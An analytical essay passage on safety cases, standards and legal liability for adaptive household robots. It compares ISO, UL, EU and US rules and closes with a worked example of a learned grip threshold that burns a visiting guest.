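Re-testing is better suited to software updates, which change every robot in the same way. The company can run all its unit tests overnight. It can't repeat a trial in 300 homes every month, but it can send the update to a few homes first. If 100 homes each take five drinks a day, they produce 3,500 handovers in a week. If the update causes one extra spill per 1,000 handovers, there is a 97% chance of at least one such spill that week. Someone would still have to recognise that the update caused it. Waymo's September 2025 update reached thousands of cars before anyone corrected its error about school buses, so the choice of the first homes and how long the company waits before updating the rest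 matter a good deal.

Monitoring works less well for a robot that has adapted to one household, because no other household has the same robot. Suppose it normally spills 1% of drinks and a bad habit raises this to 3%. At 150 drinks a month, average spills rise from 1.5 to 4.5. If the company investigates whenever a home has four or more spills in a month, it will miss the change about one month in three and have a false alarm in a normal home about once every 15 months. With 10,000 homes, that is roughly 650 false alarms a month. The company could pool the figures from all its homes, but then one household's bad habit would barely change the average.

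A company has the best safety evidence for the parts of a robot's behavior that it keeps fixed. Letting the robot continue to learn is easiest to justify where a mistake only wastes time, such as in choosing a route, and hardest where a mistake could injure someone, such as in deciding when to open the gripper.

### Is a list of conditions ever long enough?

People who favour safety cases for home robots can point out that a company can narrow the robot's use until its evidence is good enough. If the drinks robot puts the cup on a side table and backs away, it can let go once the table is carrying the weight, and it no longer has to judge a stranger's grip. If the cup also has a lid that does not leak and the drink is too cool to scald, the safety case hardly needs the claim in bold, and engineers know how to test the remaining claims. This seems right, and it means that the evidence needed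 depends as much on the job as on the robot.

The opposing view is that a home is too varied for any list of conditions to cover. Hawkins and colleagues themselves accept that nobody can list every situation in a complex, open environment such as a city street. They warn that a vague list leaves gaps, for instance if it mentions "people" without separating children from adults, while a very detailed one has too many combinations to analyse. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021) found that it is hard to cover all the dangers with standard hazard analysis because people's behaviour is uncertain. Tsai and colleagues list several changes that a robot carrying a hot drink should cope with, such as a chair in its path or a slippery floor, but add that coping with all of them would not guarantee safety in every home.

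A defender of the York method would reply that the list need not be complete if the robot can detect that it has left the stated conditions and then do something safe. But Hawkins and colleagues say that a robot will never recognise the boundary perfectly, and often has to rely on a substitute measurement. A car that can't measure rainfall directly, for instance, might use the setting of its automatic wipers. The drinks robot has no such convenient substitute for "an adult who can hold a cup in one hand". Before letting go, it could check that the person supports the cup's weight for a full second, but someone who can do that may not be able to hold the cup for ten seconds.

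The opposing view is stronger for a general-purpose robot that hands hot things to whoever is in the room, while the case for narrow use is stronger for a robot that sets down a lidded cup. Even with the second robot, the company has to allow for visitors. Its conditions of use can exclude homes with young children, but grandchildren will still visit some of the remaining homes. A trial in homes where children are never present would not test how safe the robot is around them.

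## What do standards and the law require?

The company that makes the drinks robot could sell it in the United States without showing its safety case to any product-safety regulator. In the European Union (EU), it would have to assess the risks, compile a technical file and declare that the robot meets the law, but it could often do this without an outside examiner. In both places, a court may be the first outside body to look closely at how the robot behaves around strangers, and it would do so only after the robot had injured one.

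Companies use standards to show that they have taken care. Most standards are voluntary, but under EU law, authorities presume that a product meets a legal requirement if it follows a standard that the European Commission has listed for that requirement. An American jury can treat compliance as evidence of a reasonable design and still find the design defective.

### The standard for robots at home

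The standard that best fits household robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers users of any age or ability, and any conditions of use a maker can reasonably foresee. The hazards it lists include incorrect decisions by the robot and people being unaware of the robot, either of which can lead to a coordination failure.

The standard is weaker on numerical data. ISO warned in 2014 that there were no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in collisions, and suggested that later editions might have fuller data on children, older people and pregnant women. In the draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), ISO still told designers in a footnote to consider whether certain data on approach speeds and body sizes suited older people and children.

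In June 2026, the revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The 2024 draft has clauses on restarting after a stop, keeping steady while carrying a load, and physical contact with people. It also adds cybersecurity. Its stated scope is primarily human safety, whereas the 2014 edition also covered domestic animals where appropriate.

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports criticism from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, who argues that the revision identifies hazards but has no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for how people and robots work together. This is partly unfair, because enforcement is a job for governments, and the 2024 draft includes an example of how to evaluate braking distance. A companion ISO document also describes safety tests for personal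 care robots. But manufacturers choose tests based on their own risk assessments, and may use tests that are not in the document. A company that has not thought about guests could therefore follow the standard without testing its robot with them.

### Factory robots and robots that balance

The industrial standard, ISO 10218, has more detailed rules on contact with people, but ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) assumes a workplace closed to the public, where only working adults are allowed near the robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers misuse that the company installing the robot can reasonably foresee. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes household products and aids for physically impaired people, so it does not cover a feeding arm or a household humanoid.

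For two-legged robots, the most relevant project is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers machines that may fall over when they lose power. ISO proposed it because the existing standards for factory robots and driverless trucks did not deal with that danger. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. That would put publication around mid-2028.

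ISO 25785-1 will not cover homes even when it is finished. Its draft scope refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that current standards overlook both balance and untrained users. ISO 25785-1 addresses balance, but only in places where employers can train everyone.

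### Is UL 3300 a standard for household robots?

UL 3300 is an American and Canadian standard for robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain people. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces*, it requires robots to be safe under foreseeable misuse. It also limits a robot's speed according to its height and mass, and requires that its arms cannot trap anyone.

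It also comes closest to a rule about unfamiliar partners, because it requires a robot to respond appropriately when vulnerable people interact with the robot in unexpected ways. *Accounting for the Safety of People with Disabilities in Human-Robot Interactions* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2025) uses "vulnerable persons" to include people at greater risk because of age, literacy, a physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. A visitor who has never seen the manual could fit that last description. The organisation describes this first edition as only a first step for disabled people.

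It is less clear whether UL 3300 covers a privately owned household robot. The scope in UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) refers to commercial use and excludes robots that treat or move people at home. But in *Consumer and Commercial Robots*, UL Solutions lists household robots and humanoids among the products it serves, and offers certification to both UL 3300 and ISO 13482. A buyer who sees a UL mark would need to know which standard the robot met, and for what use.

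| Standard | Foreseeable misuse | Children | Learning after sale | Unfamiliar person's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, 2014 edition | Covers foreseeable conditions of use | Users of any age, but incomplete data | No separate clause | Covers wrong decisions and people unaware of the robot |
| ISO 10218, 2025 edition | Yes | Outside its scope | No separate clause in Part 1 | Assumes working adults |
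| ISO 25785-1, draft | Specified kinds | Outside its scope | Not in the stated scope | Assumes a workplace closed to the public |
| UL 3300 | Yes | Includes people vulnerable because of age | Not in the stated scope | Requires an appropriate response |

The column on learning is nearly empty. A careful company could treat a bad habit learned from an owner as an "incorrect decision" under ISO 13482, but it would have to make that connection itself. ISO is working on common safety requirements for service and industrial robots, though these were only a working draft.

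### What a maker must show in the EU

EU law deals with changing software more directly. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, a maker's risk assessment must include hazards the maker can foresee arising as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. If a robot learns how hard its owner pulls on a mug, for example, the maker would have to consider the settings the robot could reach after months of use as well as its factory settings.

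The regulation also requires such machines, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and to communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way. But "operator" means someone who runs, adjusts or maintains the machine, so a guest who only takes a cup from a robot might not count.

An outside body must assess machine-learning software that performs a safety function and can change its own behaviour. Whether software needs this assessment may depend on what the company calls a safety function. If a fixed safety filter limits the robot's force and speed, the company could describe the learned grip rule as part of the job of serving drinks, even though a bad grip could spill hot coffee in somebody's lap. Classifying software by the harm it can cause would make more sense, and a company that treats the grip rule as ordinary task software is taking a legal risk.

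It is also uncertain whether every household robot counts as machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and a maker might argue that a towel-folding robot is such an appliance. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation, which suggests that its drafters expected the regulation to cover at least some service robots. Household robots that it does not cover would still have to meet the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires makers to consider learning functions and the risks to children, older people and disabled people.

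The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, logging and human oversight. Under its 2024 text, an AI system is high-risk if it is a listed product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse and effects on children. If a system keeps learning after sale, they must also guard against biased outputs feeding back into its training. Changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance do not trigger a new assessment.

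These duties do not yet bind makers of household robots. The Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems whose use the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It also appears to have removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules, leaving the Commission to add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. If so, machinery law's definition of a safety function will matter more than the AI Act to a company selling a drinks robot.

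### Who pays under EU law?

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, so two identical robots bought a few weeks apart could come under different rules. Each member state has to write the new directive into national law.

The new directive counts software as a product. An injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain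 liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It may still argue that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. That would be hard to argue for a robot that adapts its grip to one person, because the risk to the next person is easy to foresee.

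### The United States relies on recalls and lawsuits

The United States has no federal safety regime specific to household humanoids. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household products, but companies generally do not need its approval before selling them. A company must notify the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that its product may have a defect that creates a substantial hazard. The agency can seek a recall.

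The CPSC also takes part in writing voluntary standards. *CPSC Staff Meeting Log* (Dayal, 2021) records that two CPSC staff attended a two-day meeting on which robots UL 3300 should cover. On 31 December 2025, the US workplace safety regulator added UL 3300 to the standards its recognised laboratories can test against, according to UL Solutions' *Navigate robotics compliance standards and regulations*. This gives the standard some official standing in workplaces but does not make it compulsory for household robots.

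State law determines who pays for an injury. Most claims against manufacturers are based on one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked gripper. A design defect makes every unit too dangerous, and many states expect the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A warning defect is a failure to warn adequately about a foreseeable danger. Coordination failures rarely involve a manufacturing defect, so most of these cases would concern design or warnings.

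### When is an assistive robot a medical device?

In the United States, the rules that apply to a robot depend mainly on what its maker intends it to do, as shown by the maker's claims, the instructions and the design. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A robot arm sold to bring anyone a drink is therefore probably a consumer product. If the maker sells the same arm to help people with spinal cord injuries eat, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may well regulate it as a medical device.

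Some medical devices can be sold without first passing a demanding test. FDA rules place simple aids for daily activities, including eating aids for patients, in the lowest risk class and exempt most of them from premarket review. Powered wheelchairs are in the middle risk class, and their makers normally have to show that a new model is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one. A robot that puts a fork into someone's mouth is more complex than a simple eating aid, so its maker should not assume that the exemption applies.

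The FDA can approve certain software changes in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will test them and what effect they may have. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This could suit a feeding robot that adjusts its approach within tested limits, but not one that can learn anything its user teaches it.

EU law more explicitly counts products intended to compensate for a disability as medical devices. A robot classed as a medical device also falls outside the scope of ISO 13482, so a manufacturer has to decide early whether it is selling a household helper or a medical device.

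### China

In February 2026, a technical committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a framework for a set of humanoid robot standards, which includes safety, ethics, parts, complete robots and applications. The framework sets out which standards to write, but does not by itself determine which robots a company may sell. Under China's Civil Code, producers are liable for harm caused by defective products. If they discover a defect after sale, they must take measures such as stopping sales, giving warnings or recalling the product.

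### A month with the owner, then a visitor

Suppose a robot leaves the factory set to release a mug when somebody pulls with 6 newtons. Its owner, Martin, has weak hands and often pulls with only 3 or 4. Over a month, the robot lowers its threshold to 3 newtons, which works well for him. When his sister Anna visits, she turns the mug's handle towards her with a force of 4 newtons. The robot lets go, and the coffee burns her leg.

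At the original setting, the robot would have held on. Anna's lawyer would argue that the design is defective because it applies one man's habit to everyone. A safer design could return to 6 newtons whenever the robot does not recognise the person, or put the mug on a table. The company might reply that recognition can fail, that some guests also have weak hands, and that it had tested 3 newtons. Putting the mug on a table best answers these objections.

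The company could also argue in an American court that the robot was safe when it was sold. Anna's lawyer would answer that the learning rule was already in the software then, even if the dangerous setting was not. That seems right, because the company designed the robot to change in this way. The company's argument is even weaker under the EU directive. Martin also would not become the robot's legal manufacturer by using it, because the Machinery Regulation does not treat changes that the manufacturer planned as substantial modifications.

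The manual might have warned Martin that the robot adapts to him and that guests should take drinks from the table, but Anna never saw it. She would have heard a spoken warning from the robot just before the handover, though she might not have understood it in time. In both legal systems, a warning does not necessarily excuse a dangerous design, and many American courts expect a company to adopt a reasonable safer design even if it could have printed a warning instead.

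An update could change the result. If the company knew of similar burns and sent no safety update, Anna's case would be stronger in the EU, where the lack of one can make a product defective. Many American states also require a seller to warn of a danger it discovers after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so, but far fewer impose a general duty to repair products already sold. If the company offered an update and Martin refused to install it, the company could argue that the installation was outside its control. That argument would be weaker if the robot could have stopped handing out hot drinks until he installed it.

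Martin's conduct also affects who pays if he switched off a guest mode to save time. Suppose Anna's losses are 50,000 dollars or euros, and a court holds the company 70% responsible, Martin 20% and Anna 10% because she was looking at her phone. In an American state where each party pays only its own share, the company owes her 35,000. In a state that lets her recover Martin's share from the company too, she can collect up to 45,000 from it. The EU directive also lets her seek 45,000 from the company, because Martin's contribution does not reduce the company's liability to her. The company may then be able to recover some of that from Martin under national law. A few American states still bar a negligence claim if the injured person was at fault at all.

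Anna would also need the robot's log to prove that its threshold had fallen to 3 newtons. An EU court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented a plausible claim, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also ease her burden of proof if the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove and a defect is at least likely. American courts can order disclosure too, but proving that a better design was possible often requires an expert, whose fee may exceed the compensation for a modest burn.

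Even in the EU, the log may have been deleted by the time she sues. She generally has three years to sue from when she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The Machinery Regulation requires records of safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems to be kept for only one year, so that the authorities can check them. If the company classified the grip rule as ordinary task software, it may not have had to keep that record at all.
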